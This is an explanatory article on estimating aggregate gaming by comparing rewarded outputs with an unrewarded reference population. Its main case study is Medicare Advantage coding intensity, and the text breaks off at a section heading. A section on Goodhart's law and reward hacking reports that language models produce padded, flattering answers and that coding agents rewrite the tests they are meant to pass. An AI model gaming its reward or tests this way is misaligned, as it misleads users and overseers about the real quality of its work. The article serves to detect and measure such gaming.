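# Detecting aggregate gaming by comparison with an unoptimized reference population

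## Why a pattern can show what no single output shows

People, firms and AI models that are rewarded for a measured result sometimes game it, meaning they raise the measurement without improving what it stands for. Some gaming is fraud, which an auditor can prove from the right file. But much of it consists of judgment calls that are each defensible, and their bias toward the reward shows only when many are counted together. To estimate that bias, researchers compare the outputs with those of a similar group that had a much weaker reward or none. Economists do this with tax returns and hospital bills, and machine-learning researchers do something similar with language models.

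Suppose two offices settle insurance claims, and each has 10,000 borderline cases. In each case, the rules permit two readings, one of which pays more, and a competent reviewer would accept either. Clerks in the first office earn a flat salary and choose the higher-paying reading 50% of the time. Clerks in the second office earn a bonus that grows with the payments and choose it 54% of the time.

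Could that be luck? The standard error of the difference (roughly, how far apart two such percentages would typically land by chance alone) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0071,$$

or 0.71 percentage points. The gap of 4 points is about 5.7 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large less than once in ten million tries. It amounts to some 400 decisions more than the salaried office's rate would lead one to expect.

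Which 400? Nobody can say. The bonus office made 5,400 better-paid decisions, and about 5,000 of them would have been there anyway. An auditor who pulled one at random and called it a product of the bonus would be wrong more than nine times in ten, and on reopening the file would find a defensible reading. (The 400 is also a net figure. If the bonus tipped 450 cases one way and some oddity of the office tipped 50 the other way, the count would look the same.)

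The result depends on the number of cases. With 100 cases per office, the same 4-point difference would be about half a standard error, which could easily be chance. It takes roughly 1,250 cases per office to reach two standard errors. The result also depends on the decisions being independent, and they rarely are. If each office has twenty clerks with 500 cases apiece, and clerks' personal rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points because of temperament and training, the difference shrinks from 5.7 standard errors to about 2.3. That is still suggestive, but chance would produce it far more often than once in ten million.

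### What goes into the gap

The bonus clerks are the incentivized population, which means the people, firms or models rewarded according to some measure of their outputs. The salaried clerks are the reference population, a comparable group who produced their outputs without that reward, or with a much weaker one. The aggregate gap is the difference between the two populations' outputs, either in the average or in the whole distribution.

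What one would really like to know is how the bonus clerks would have settled their own 10,000 cases had there been no bonus. Those missing decisions make up the counterfactual distribution. No one ever observes it, and the reference population is only a stand-in for it. Write $\bar{Y}_I$ for the incentivized population's average, $\bar{Y}_R$ for the reference population's, and $\bar{Y}_I^0$ for the counterfactual average. Then

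$$\bar{Y}_I - \bar{Y}_R = (\bar{Y}_I - \bar{Y}_I^0) + (\bar{Y}_I^0 - \bar{Y}_R).$$

The algebra is trivial, since the added term cancels. The first bracket is the effect of the reward. The second holds every way in which the reference population is a bad stand-in, and it helps to split it up:

**observed gap = effect of the reward + difference in the cases handled + difference in measurement + drift or contamination of the baseline**

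The cases might differ because the bonus office serves a district where the facts support the better-paid reading slightly more often. The measurement might differ because the two offices record the same decision differently, perhaps because one office's form has the better-paid box already ticked. Either would be a confounder, a difference between the populations, other than the reward, that also shifts their outputs.

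Baseline drift is change over time in the reference population, or in how it is measured, that is unrelated to the reward under study. It matters most when the reference is the same office in an earlier year. If a new rulebook would have moved everybody from 50% to 52% anyway, half of the 4-point gap comes from the rulebook rather than the bonus. Baseline contamination happens when the reference population comes under the reward or copies those who are under it. For example, salaried clerks who learn the job from former bonus clerks will pick up their habits. This copying makes the gap too small, so a gap of zero does not rule out gaming.

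All of these can operate at once. An observed gap of 4 points could consist of 3 points from the reward, 1.5 from different cases and 0.5 from the form, less 1 point hidden by contamination. More data would not correct any of this. With a million cases in each office, the standard error would fall to 0.07 points and the gap would be about 57 standard errors, but it would still include the 2 points of confounding.

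Dartmouth's *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013), a page on the economist's research, describes how Zitzewitz and a colleague, Zinman, compared the snowfall that ski resorts report with the snowfall at government weather stations. The resorts consistently report more. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, since resorts are likely to be built where more snow falls. But the gap widens at weekends, particularly at resorts that cater to experts or lie within driving distance of a major city. A resort's altitude doesn't change at the weekend, but how much it stands to gain from a good report does, so confounding is a much less plausible explanation for the weekend increase than for the gap as a whole.

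### Gaming and genuine response

Even if every nuisance term is zero and the bonus caused all 400 extra decisions, the clerks may not have gamed anything. Perhaps the bonus made them read the files more carefully, and they found supporting evidence that salaried clerks tend to miss. That would be a genuine response, meaning a change caused by the reward that improves what the measure should track. Gaming raises the measured result but leaves the underlying thing unchanged or worse. Neither definition requires intent, because a clerk may lean toward the bonus in good faith and the term "gaming" also has to cover AI models.

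So the reward's effect includes both gaming and genuine response, and the gap measures only their total. The rate would be 54% with 400 gamed decisions, or with 100 gamed decisions and 300 honest discoveries.

In *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025) examine this difficulty for reports that are either true or false. They show that an estimate of the incentive's effect on what people report mixes false reports with real changes. Using the ages, education and marital status of 30,000 real credit-card customers, they simulated loan applications in which some applicants truly became employed and others only wrote that they were. An estimator based on the incentive's direct effect on reported employment recovered the right share of false reports only when nobody's employment had truly changed. Separating false reports from real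 changes requires evidence beyond the difference in reports, such as a later outcome that depends on having a job and not on claiming one.

Disputes over large sums of money depend on this. Private insurers in the US Medicare program tend to be paid more when they record more diagnoses. The extra diagnoses they record cost an estimated $28 billion in 2026, but heavier coding is "not necessarily fraudulent", according to KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026).

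### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996, and Marilyn Strathern popularized it a year later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes attempts to formalize it mathematically as recent. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

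In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the difference depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often the two differ by a very large amount. In the clerks' case, the office would report 54% under either form, but the accuracy of their decisions would stay the same under the weak form and fall under the strong one.

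The same problem arises in AI models through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Lambert's simplest illustration is a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and over many rounds learns to heat the room when it is cold. A language model's reward is harder to specify because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Developers therefore collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model. The model before this training is the starting model, which papers also call the base, initial or reference policy. Developers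 commonly keep a copy of it and penalize the model in training for differing too much from that copy. The copy is also an obvious reference population, because giving both models the same prompts removes the difference in cases.

Reward hacking means that an AI model scores well on its training or test reward without achieving the intended task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) mentions a racing program that circles through the same checkpoints forever to collect points, and self-driving cars that, rewarded for average speed, could block highway on-ramps. Those cases are easy to spot. In language models, reward hacking ranges from padded, flattering answers to coding agents that rewrite the tests they should pass. A padded answer can be harder to recognize as reward hacking because it may still be a good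 answer.

Formal definitions of reward hacking tend to cover many outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says it occurs when optimization systematically shifts probability toward outputs that the reward favors while true quality falls. A single transcript cannot show such a shift because it is a property of a distribution.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, go further and build the reference population into the definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true goal across the behavior of a base policy. In their traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when cars drive roughly as humans do. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy makes the true result worse than the base policy's. A model that became much more useful overall but picked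 up a mild habit of flattery would not meet this demanding threshold, though the flattery could still count as reward hacking under the broader definition above. The broader definition is more useful for detecting small tendencies like this.

### Is there a lean, how large is it, and who is responsible?

These questions need different amounts of evidence. Whether a lean exists is the easiest to settle. The two offices differ by 5.7 standard errors, or by 2.3 if clerks have strong personal habits. Estimating the size of the lean takes more evidence. Chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 2.6 to 5.4 points, or 260 to 540 decisions. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, and the range is valid only if confounding, drift and contamination are all zero.

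It is even harder to tell which clerks are responsible. A clerk with 500 cases who leans by 4 points is only 1.8 standard errors above 50%, and a personal rate of 54% is unremarkable given the ordinary differences between clerks. The office total would be the same if all twenty clerks leaned by 4 points or if ten leaned by 8 and the others not at all.

Comparing raw rates can even cast suspicion on the wrong party. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two health insurers. The first has healthy members, 5% of whom have some condition, and reports 10%. The second has sicker members, with a true rate of 12%, and reports about 14%. The second insurer reports more illness, but the first exaggerates more, by 5 points compared with about 2. Chang and colleagues prove that, because nobody sees the true rates, the reports alone give only a lower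 bound on each insurer's reluctance to game. They can rank the insurers, but only by estimating what each would have reported for the other's members, assuming that the data capture every relevant difference between those members. The ranking still doesn't show which of an insurer's reports are false.

Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, distinguish detecting that a signal is present from identifying where it is, which is much harder. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retell John Tukey's story of a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is delighted that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance alone. Tukey's remedy was to test the whole collection at once by comparing the number of significant results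 with the number expected. Evidence can then be "cumulatively substantial" even when each piece is weak. In one of Donoho and Jin's simulations, 1,000 of a million scores are shifted up by two standard deviations. About 23,000 of the others exceed two standard deviations by chance, so the 1,000 cannot be picked out, but a test on the whole set clearly distinguishes such data from pure noise.

Ordinary fraud detection instead looks for odd individual records, on the theory that a false record will look unlike a true one. Chang and colleagues object that this fails when gaming is common or when it changes each record only slightly. A small bias across many borderline cases meets both conditions. Zapzalka and colleagues tested the approach on their simulated loans by training an anomaly detector on honest records of employed people. They then raised the share of false reports from zero to 20%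 among applicants who claimed a job. The detector's estimate did not respond, because a false claim of employment looks just like a true one.

Judging a population by its own average can also hide a shift in the population as a whole. Donoho and Jin, working with gene measurements from cancer patients, first rescaled every score by the mean and spread of the whole collection, because theory alone gave a poor picture of what "no effect" looked like. That is sensible when only a few genes matter. Rescaling the bonus office's results the same way would make 54% the definition of normal and remove the lean from the data before anyone had looked for it, so the 50% baseline has to come from elsewhere.

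## Medicare Advantage: diagnoses with and without a payment attached

Older Americans can get Medicare through the traditional program, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or through a private Medicare Advantage plan. The traditional program is the outside baseline for the private plans. Both use the same diagnosis codes, but the private plans have much more to gain from recording more illness.

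The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, compares the two every year. It wants to know how far private plans' risk scores, which rise with each recorded illness, exceed what the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. It calls the excess coding intensity. In MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the projected cost is $22 billion in 2026, out of $615 billion that Medicare will pay the plans. (KFF's $28 billion for 2026 matches the figure MedPAC gives for 2025.)

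### What one more diagnosis is worth

Medicare pays a private plan a fixed sum for each member, however much care the member uses. If the sum were the same for everybody, plans would make money on healthy members and lose it on sick ones. So the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, multiplies the sum by a risk score, which is 1 for a person of average expected cost. The score starts from the member's age and sex, and many of the conditions the plan reports add to it.

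KFF illustrates the arithmetic with an imaginary Mr. Smith, who is 73 and has diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member. Suppose the plan reviews his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity.

| | Two conditions | Morbid obesity added |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
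| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Extra for having both | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | – | 0.186 |
| Sum | 1.034 | 1.220 |
| After dividing by 1.067 and cutting 5.9% | 0.912 | 1.076 |
| Yearly payment | $10,943 | $12,911 |

The added code is worth $1,968 a year, or 18%, although Mr. Smith is equally ill in both columns. Dividing by 1.067 keeps the average score at 1 over time. The 5.9% cut is the legal minimum and applies to heavy and light coders alike. KFF prints 0.336 for heart failure, but the figure must be 0.360 to give its total of 1.034.

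Traditional Medicare mostly pays by the procedure. A doctor has to list a diagnosis that supports the service, but listing others usually earns nothing, and doctors leave some out. These omissions distort the prices, because CMS uses traditional Medicare's bills to work out how much each condition should add to the score. When doctors leave a condition off the bill, the cost of treating it is still in the data and gets attributed to the conditions they did list. A private plan that lists everything therefore collects an inflated price for the usual conditions and a further payment for the ones that traditional Medicare's doctors tend to omit.

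### The estimate for 2024, step by step

MedPAC uses a method that Kronick and Chua devised in 2021, the demographic estimate of coding intensity, or DECI. Comparing average risk scores directly would mix coding with real differences between the populations, since one might simply be older. DECI therefore brings in a second score that coding cannot raise. It is the cost one would expect from a person's age, sex, residence in an institution such as a nursing home, and eligibility for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The estimate is a ratio of two ratios:

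$$1+\text{coding intensity}=\frac{\text{diagnosis-based score, private}\;/\;\text{diagnosis-based score, traditional}}{\text{demographic score, private}\;/\;\text{demographic score, traditional}}$$

The 2024 calculation covers continuing members, those who have been in Medicare long enough for their diagnoses to count, but excludes people with kidney failure, for whom CMS uses other formulas. Each pair of scores in the table lists private plans first and traditional Medicare second. MedPAC publishes the scores and the 15.4% gap. The other gaps are calculated by dividing the scores in the same way.

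| Group | Diagnosis-based scores | Demographic scores | Share of private members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Medicaid | 1.067 / 0.950 | 0.911 / 0.921 | 76.8% | 14% |
| Partial Medicaid | 1.363 / 1.078 | 1.001 / 0.997 | 8.1% | 26% |
| Full Medicaid | 1.645 / 1.342 | 1.246 / 1.204 | 14.2% | 18% |
| In an institution | 2.436 / 2.203 | 4.847 / 4.815 | 1.0% | 10% |
| Weighted average | 1.186 / 1.028 | 1.004 / 1.005 | | 15.4% |

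The averages in the bottom row give both populations the private plans' mix of groups. Otherwise a larger share of low-income members would look like heavier coding. Then, allowing for rounding,

$$\frac{1.186/1.028}{1.004/1.005}=\frac{1.153}{0.999}\approx 1.154.$$

Continuing members of private plans have risk scores 15.4% higher than expected from their demographics. The demographic ratio is almost exactly 1, so once the groups have equal weights, the demographic correction changes the result very little. Nearly all of the remaining difference in risk scores counts as coding.

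New members make up 8.1% of the total. Their scores don't yet depend on diagnoses, so MedPAC sets their coding intensity at zero. They also have low scores, which reduces their weight in payments to 4.4%. The figure for everyone without kidney failure is therefore

$$0.956\times 1.154+0.044\times 1.000\approx 1.147,$$

or 14.7% above traditional Medicare. The statutory cut brings this down to 1.147 × 0.941 = 1.079, which leaves an excess of 7.9%. (Members with kidney failure have a smaller gap, about 8% before any cut, and including them lowers the 14.7% to about 14%.)

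How large would the cut have to be to remove the whole excess? The answer is 12.8%, because the cut applies to the private plans' higher score. If traditional Medicare's average is 100, the private average is 114.7, and taking 14.7 away from 114.7 is a reduction of 12.8%:

$$1-\frac{1}{1.147}\approx 0.128.$$

A cut of 14.7% would overshoot and leave the private plans at about 98.

### Are the two populations equally ill?

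DECI is correct only if people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and institutional status are, on average, equally ill in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. MedPAC (2026) acknowledges on a conference poster that the method attributes any remaining difference to coding rather than worse health.

A fairly small error in the demographic adjustment would change the estimate a lot. If the private plans' continuing members were 5% sicker than their demographics suggest, their coding intensity would be 1.154/1.05 − 1, or 9.9%, instead of 15.4%. If they were 5% healthier, it would be 21.5%. Both populations number in the tens of millions, so random variation contributes little error.

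MedPAC has tested the assumption by adding characteristics to its model. The main model sorts people into 96 cells (12 age bands, two sexes and four Medicaid or institutional statuses). One alternative splits every cell by race, another adds the original reason for joining Medicare, such as disability, and a third does both. All three produced estimates within 1 percentage point of the main one. Race made the most difference, raising the estimate by 0.7 points under the older payment formula and 0.6 under the newer one. These results are reassuring about race and disability, but much less informative about traits that enrollment files don't record, such as how readily people go to the doctor.

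Until 2023, MedPAC used a method that compared groups matched by age, sex and length of enrollment. MedPAC's *Estimating Medicare Advantage coding intensity and favorable selection* (2024) describes a revision of that method to account for Medicaid eligibility. The revised method gave results much like DECI's for 2007 to 2021, but both match people on demographics, so they could share the same error.

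A better check is to measure illness without relying on the plans' diagnosis codes, as Oseran and colleagues did in 2025 with laboratory data and medical records. Four of the five chronic conditions they examined, including obesity and chronic kidney disease, were about equally common in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, according to AJMC's *Similar Chronic Condition Rates in MA, FFS Beneficiaries Raise Concerns About Overpayments* (2025). Yet another analysis that MedPAC cites found that, in the records that determine payment, private plans report obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare does and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often. Sicker members are a poor explanation for gaps of that size.

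The fifth condition, diabetes, was in fact more common in the private plans, so at least some of their extra diabetes codes reflect additional cases. But MedPAC found that the plans still recorded the higher-paying diagnosis, diabetes with complications, far more often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes without complications less often.

The insurers have evidence on their side too. Inovalon, a health data company, compared 10,287 people who joined a private plan within three months of turning 65 with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare. In this study, which the insurers' trade group AHIP supported, it concluded that private plans attract the costlier patients. Lieberman and Ginsburg reply, in the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), that continuously insured recent retirees cannot represent 35.5 million members, many of whom are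 older, disabled or previously uninsured. (Ginsburg was himself a MedPAC commissioner until 2022. Two sitting and two former commissioners rejected the commission's overpayment estimates in 2024.)

MedPAC's own work on spending suggests the opposite. It estimates that Medicare Advantage members would have cost traditional Medicare about 9% less than their risk scores predict, based largely on what people cost before they switched. MedPAC counts this difference as a separate overpayment, worth $57 billion in 2026. The cause may be members' habits rather than their health, but if better health explains some of the difference, DECI understates coding.

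Researchers using other assumptions also find gaps of a similar size. Curto and colleagues (2025), in *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage*, found an average of 8.4% for 2014, after allowing for differences in mortality. Jacobs and Layton followed people who moved from traditional Medicare into private plans and found 18.6% for 2021. MedPAC says both are slightly above its own estimates. Others infer coding from how average risk scores change with the private plans' market share. None of this proves that the two groups are equally ill, but it makes it unlikely that the gap is mostly a difference in health.

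### An overpayment need not be gaming

MedPAC counts both thorough record-keeping and fraud as coding intensity, and says the available data often cannot separate them. Paragon Health Institute's *Digging into MedPACs Medicare Advantage Estimates* (2024) argues that doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to code fully, and that some risk scores there are therefore too low.

Traditional Medicare's diagnosis codes are incomplete, but how much that matters depends on the question. MedPAC asks what Medicare would have paid for the same people in traditional Medicare. The correct baseline for that question is the codes that traditional Medicare's doctors would have written, even if they omit some illnesses. Estimating how many of the extra diagnoses are false requires a different baseline, the patients' actual health. If traditional Medicare misses a lot of real illness, much of the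 14.7% could reflect accurate diagnoses.

Some of the extra codes come from health risk assessments, which private plans send nurses or doctors to carry out, and from chart reviews, in which plans pay staff to search medical charts for conditions that no one had reported. In 2022, 5.7 million recorded conditions appeared only on an assessment and 9.0 million only in a chart review, with no other record that a doctor or hospital had treated them that year. MedPAC attributes about $34 billion of payments in 2023 to the two sources together, or about half of all coding intensity.

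An untreated condition can still be real, as Mr. Smith's obesity may be. But reviewers checking charts for accuracy should find some diagnoses to delete. Arnold Ventures' *Comments on the CY 2027 Medicare Advantage Advance Rate Notice* (2026) cites an analysis of billions of records in which 97% of chart reviews increased the number of diagnoses rather than reducing it. Honest reviewers would also mostly add codes if doctors mostly leave diagnoses out, so the 97% figure suggests gaming but doesn't prove it.

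MedPAC reports a result from Meyers and colleagues that is harder to explain away. They followed the patients of primary care doctors who joined corporate practices. Risk scores for members of private plans rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but the patients did not use correspondingly more care, and a risk score calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. The prescription score is a held-out measure, meaning that it measures the same quality but the people optimizing are not rewarded for it. If the doctors had been finding a great deal of neglected illness, at least some of it would probably have led to treatment.

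### The spread across insurers

The 14.7% is an average over companies that vary widely. Among the ten largest in 2024, MedPAC's estimates run from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. Eight of the ten were above the level the statutory cut offsets. About half of all companies in the market were below that level and so lost money from the cut, but they had only 16% of the members.

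This is why MedPAC doesn't recommend raising the cut to 12.8% for everyone. A company that codes lightly would lose still more money for excess coding it hadn't done, while a company coding 20% above traditional Medicare would keep part of its advantage. MedPAC would first stop counting diagnoses from health risk assessments, then adjust for the remaining difference in coding, possibly with larger cuts for companies that code more heavily.

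The best-known figures for individual companies come from *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (Kronick, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Using 2021 data on 697 contracts from 193 insurers, they estimated that extra coding brought in $33 billion. UnitedHealth Group received 42% of this, about $14 billion, as AJMC (2025) reports, while Kaiser Permanente's risk scores were below the industry average. Curto and colleagues, whose method tries to allow for differences in health, also found a wide range among the eight largest insurers in 2014, from 3.4% to 12.7%.

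Assuming equal illness is riskier for one company than for the whole market, where insurers with unusually healthy members can offset those with unusually sick ones. A difference as large as the one between UnitedHealth and Kaiser probably isn't due to chance differences in their members' health, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between two mid-sized companies could easily be.

Even a rough ranking may help auditors, who can check only a small sample of members. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking contracts by coding intensity for this purpose.

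### V28 and the argument over 2026

In 2024 CMS began to replace version 24 of its payment formula with version 28 (V28). Under V28, CMS no longer pays for about 2,000 diagnosis codes that it considered especially easy to exploit. It also pays the same amount for diabetes with and without complications, so recording the complications no longer raises the diabetes payment. V28 accounted for a third of the risk score in 2024 and two-thirds in 2025, and has accounted for all of it since 2026.

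MedPAC scored the 2024 records under both formulas. Coding intensity was about 18% under V24 and 9% under V28. The patients and their diagnoses were identical, so this halving came entirely from the formula and involved no change in how anyone coded. (The 14.7% calculated earlier uses the 2024 blend, two parts V24 to one part V28.)

The effect differed a great deal between insurers. Those more than 25% above traditional Medicare under V24 fell by an average of 23.3 points, while those below traditional Medicare barely changed. But three companies that were between 14.5% and 14.9% above traditional Medicare under V24 were 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% above it under V28, so their similar V24 totals must have come from quite different diagnoses. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026) found the same unevenness in 2021 data,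 with risk scores 5.8% lower on average under V28.

MedPAC has no risk scores yet for 2025 or 2026, so it projects them. It starts from the 14.7% for 2024 and each year subtracts 2.9 points for the next third of the V28 phase-in and adds 0.7 for growth in coding. This gives 12.5% for 2025 and 10.3% for 2026. The statutory cut of 5.9% lowers the 2026 figure to about 4% (1.103 × 0.941 = 1.038), which is the percentage used to calculate the $22 billion.

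The assumed growth of 0.7 points a year is the weakest part of the projection, because it comes from a single year's change, 2023 to 2024, measured under the old formula. A year earlier, MedPAC had assumed growth of 1.6 points a year, which contributed to a projection of 16.4% for 2025, almost 4 points above the present one. If growth returned to 1.6 points in both years, coding intensity in 2026 would be 12.1%, and the excess after the cut would be about 5.5% instead of 4%.

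In January 2026, four CMS officials, Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, published a much lower estimate in *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare Advantage*. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that the officials applied V28 to records from 2022, two years before V28 took effect. The officials found that 1.5 to 2.0 points of excess would have remained after the statutory cut.

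The industry took this as a refutation of MedPAC. In *MedPAC - with a grain of salt*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) wrote that the CMS analysis "raises serious questions about MedPAC's methodology" and shows that coding intensity is much lower than MedPAC reports.

But the officials used MedPAC's method. When they applied it to 2022 with the formula then in force, they found the same excess as MedPAC, about 17% before the cut and 10% after it. The 1.5% to 2.0% and the 4% differ because they are for different years. Chernew and three co-authors gave this reply for MedPAC in February 2026, citing the payment formula and the trend.

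The estimates are reasonably consistent. With the statutory cut undone, the officials' range becomes about 8% for 2022. MedPAC estimates about 9% for 2024 under V28 and projects about 10% for 2026. That is growth of roughly half a percentage point a year, which is slow compared with the previous decade.

For payments in 2026, MedPAC's figure is the one to use, with a wide margin for the growth rate. The officials' figure is an estimate of what V28 would have done if insurers had kept coding as they did under V24, so Adler and colleagues think it probably overstates the formula's real effect. Buck is right, though, that the problem has shrunk. MedPAC's estimate of the excess fell from 10% in 2023 to 4% in 2026.

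AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) makes an older and weaker industry argument, that CMS rebutted the estimates by keeping the cut at the legal minimum of 5.9%. But CMS has applied the minimum every year since 2014, both when MedPAC's estimate of the remaining excess was 2% and when it was 10%, so the size of the cut evidently does not depend on the size of the excess.

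Whether the excess stays near 4% depends on how insurers respond, and they have adapted before. The excess was also 4% in 2018, when the cut first reached 5.9%, but had grown to about 10% by 2022 (Correa and Patil, *The Game(ing) isn't Over*). From 2027 CMS will also stop paying for diagnoses from chart reviews that have no link to a medical visit, which it expects to lower payments by 1.5%. KFF found that these made up only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, and insurers may now try harder to link the reviews to visits. Fiedler (Brookings Institution, 2026) similarly expects that plans barred from one source of diagnoses would turn to others, partly by taking up doctors' time with visits of little medical value.

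### A shrinking and partly contaminated baseline

Private plans covered 37% of eligible people in 2018 and, according to Lieberman and Ginsburg, 56% by October 2025, so the reference population is now the smaller group. It still has about 28 million people, enough for a precise average, but they may be becoming less like the people who left.

MedPAC discusses this risk in connection with spending. People who stay in traditional Medicare may more often have supplementary insurance that covers their share of the bills, and so may use more care. For DECI, the direction of the error is unclear. More visits give doctors more chances to record a diagnosis, which would raise the baseline and hide some of the private plans' coding. But if the people who leave have many untreated problems, the baseline becomes healthier and DECI counts the difference as coding. MedPAC has found that the spending differences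 persist in places where private plans have a larger share of the market, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't test whether the two groups are equally ill.

Contamination biases the comparison in a clearer direction, making the gap too small. Some doctors in traditional Medicare belong to accountable care organizations, groups that can keep part of the savings when their patients cost less than a target. The target rises when patients look sicker, so these doctors also gain from recording more diagnoses. Carlin, Feldman and Jung (2024), in *The mechanics of risk adjustment and incentives for coding intensity*, found that health risk assessments meaningfully affect measured risk in traditional Medicare as well. Doctors who treat patients in both programs may also carry coding habits from one to the other.

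MedPAC expects the effect to be limited, because CMS caps the yearly growth in these organizations' risk scores and the organizations do not use chart reviews, but it does not estimate the size. If, for illustration, half of the patients in traditional Medicare had doctors with such an incentive, and it raised those patients' risk scores by 4%, the baseline would be 2% too high and the true figure would be about 17% instead of 14.7%.

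Someone studying how the reward affects coding should make that correction, because the comparison needs doctors who have no such reward. For MedPAC's budget question, the baseline can stay as it is, because some of the private plans' members would have had doctors who do have the reward if they had stayed in traditional Medicare.

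## Separating false reporting from real differences between patients

MedPAC's estimate depends on the assumption that people with the same demographics are equally ill in both programs. Other researchers have tried to avoid that assumption. Two economists tracked the average risk score of whole counties as private enrollment grew. A group of computer scientists and health researchers estimated what each insurer would report about its rivals' members. They later checked whether reported illnesses have the same consequences as real ones.

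All of them call the problem upcoding, but they don't all measure the same thing. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) points out that some people reserve the word for fraud, while the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applies it whenever a patient is coded as sicker than they would be if payment didn't depend on the coding. The county method measures upcoding in a broad sense like RAND's, and only the check on consequences tries to count false diagnoses.

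### A county's average when people change plans

Suppose 100 people in a county have Medicare, and traditional Medicare's coding would give them an average risk score of 1.00. Private plans add 0.10 to the score of anyone who joins. At first the 20 healthiest people are in private plans. Then 20 somewhat less healthy people join.

| Average recorded score | 20% in private plans | 40% in private plans |
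|---|---|---|
| Private plans | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Traditional Medicare | 1.075 | 1.133 |
| Whole county | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Comparing the two programs directly would be misleading here. Private members have lower scores in both columns, so private plans seem to code lightly. Both programs' averages also rise, although nobody has become sicker, because the people who move to private plans are sicker than the existing private members and healthier than the people who stay in the other program.

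The county average avoids this problem. Moving people between programs doesn't change how much illness the county has, so the average rises only because 20 more people have gained an extra 0.10. That adds 20 × 0.10 = 2 points to the county's total score, or 0.02 per person. Dividing by the change in the private share gives back the coding effect:

$$\frac{1.04-1.02}{0.40-0.20}=0.10.$$

In general, if $h$ is the average score that everyone in a county would have under traditional coding, $q$ is the share of people in private plans, and $a$ is the amount that private coding adds to a score, then the county average is $h+qa$, which has slope $a$ with respect to $q$. The slope doesn't depend on which people switch to private plans, because $h$ is an average over everyone in both kinds of plan.

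Geruso and Layton (2016), in *Upcoding or Selection?*, applied this to 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011. In 2006 Medicare had introduced a drug benefit that only private insurers could sell, and many sold it together with a private health plan. The private share of Medicare doubled nationally between 2005 and 2011, but it grew much faster in some counties than in others. In simplified form, they estimated

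$$r_{ct}=\gamma_c+\gamma_t+\beta_0\,q_{ct}+\beta_1\,q_{c,t-1}+\text{controls}+\varepsilon_{ct},$$

where $r_{ct}$ is the average score in county $c$ and year $t$. The term $\gamma_c$ absorbs lasting differences between counties, and $\gamma_t$ absorbs changes that affect the whole country, including national baseline drift. What remains is whether scores rose more in counties where private enrollment rose more.

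The equation includes the private share twice because risk scores use the previous year's diagnoses. Someone who switches to a private plan in January keeps a score based on diagnoses from traditional Medicare for the rest of that year. Private coding should therefore affect $\beta_1$ and leave $\beta_0$ at zero.

Geruso and Layton found that a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of a county's Medicare members in private plans increased the county's average score by 0.0064 a year later, but had no clear effect in the same year. So private plans gave their members scores about 6.4% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. Without correction, the higher scores would have cost about $10.5 billion a year, or $640 per private member.

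The true effect may have been somewhat larger. People who join a private plan on turning 65 can go two years before its diagnoses count, and when Geruso and Layton allowed for a two-year delay the total came to 8.7%, though from fewer years of data. The effect also varied with the type of plan. Plans owned by doctors or hospitals raised scores by 16%, presumably because they have more influence over what doctors write down. The published version, Geruso and Layton's *Upcoding* (2020), gives the range as 6% to 16%. (These figures are well below MedPAC's 14.7% for 2024, but they come from more than a decade earlier.)

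### What else could raise the average

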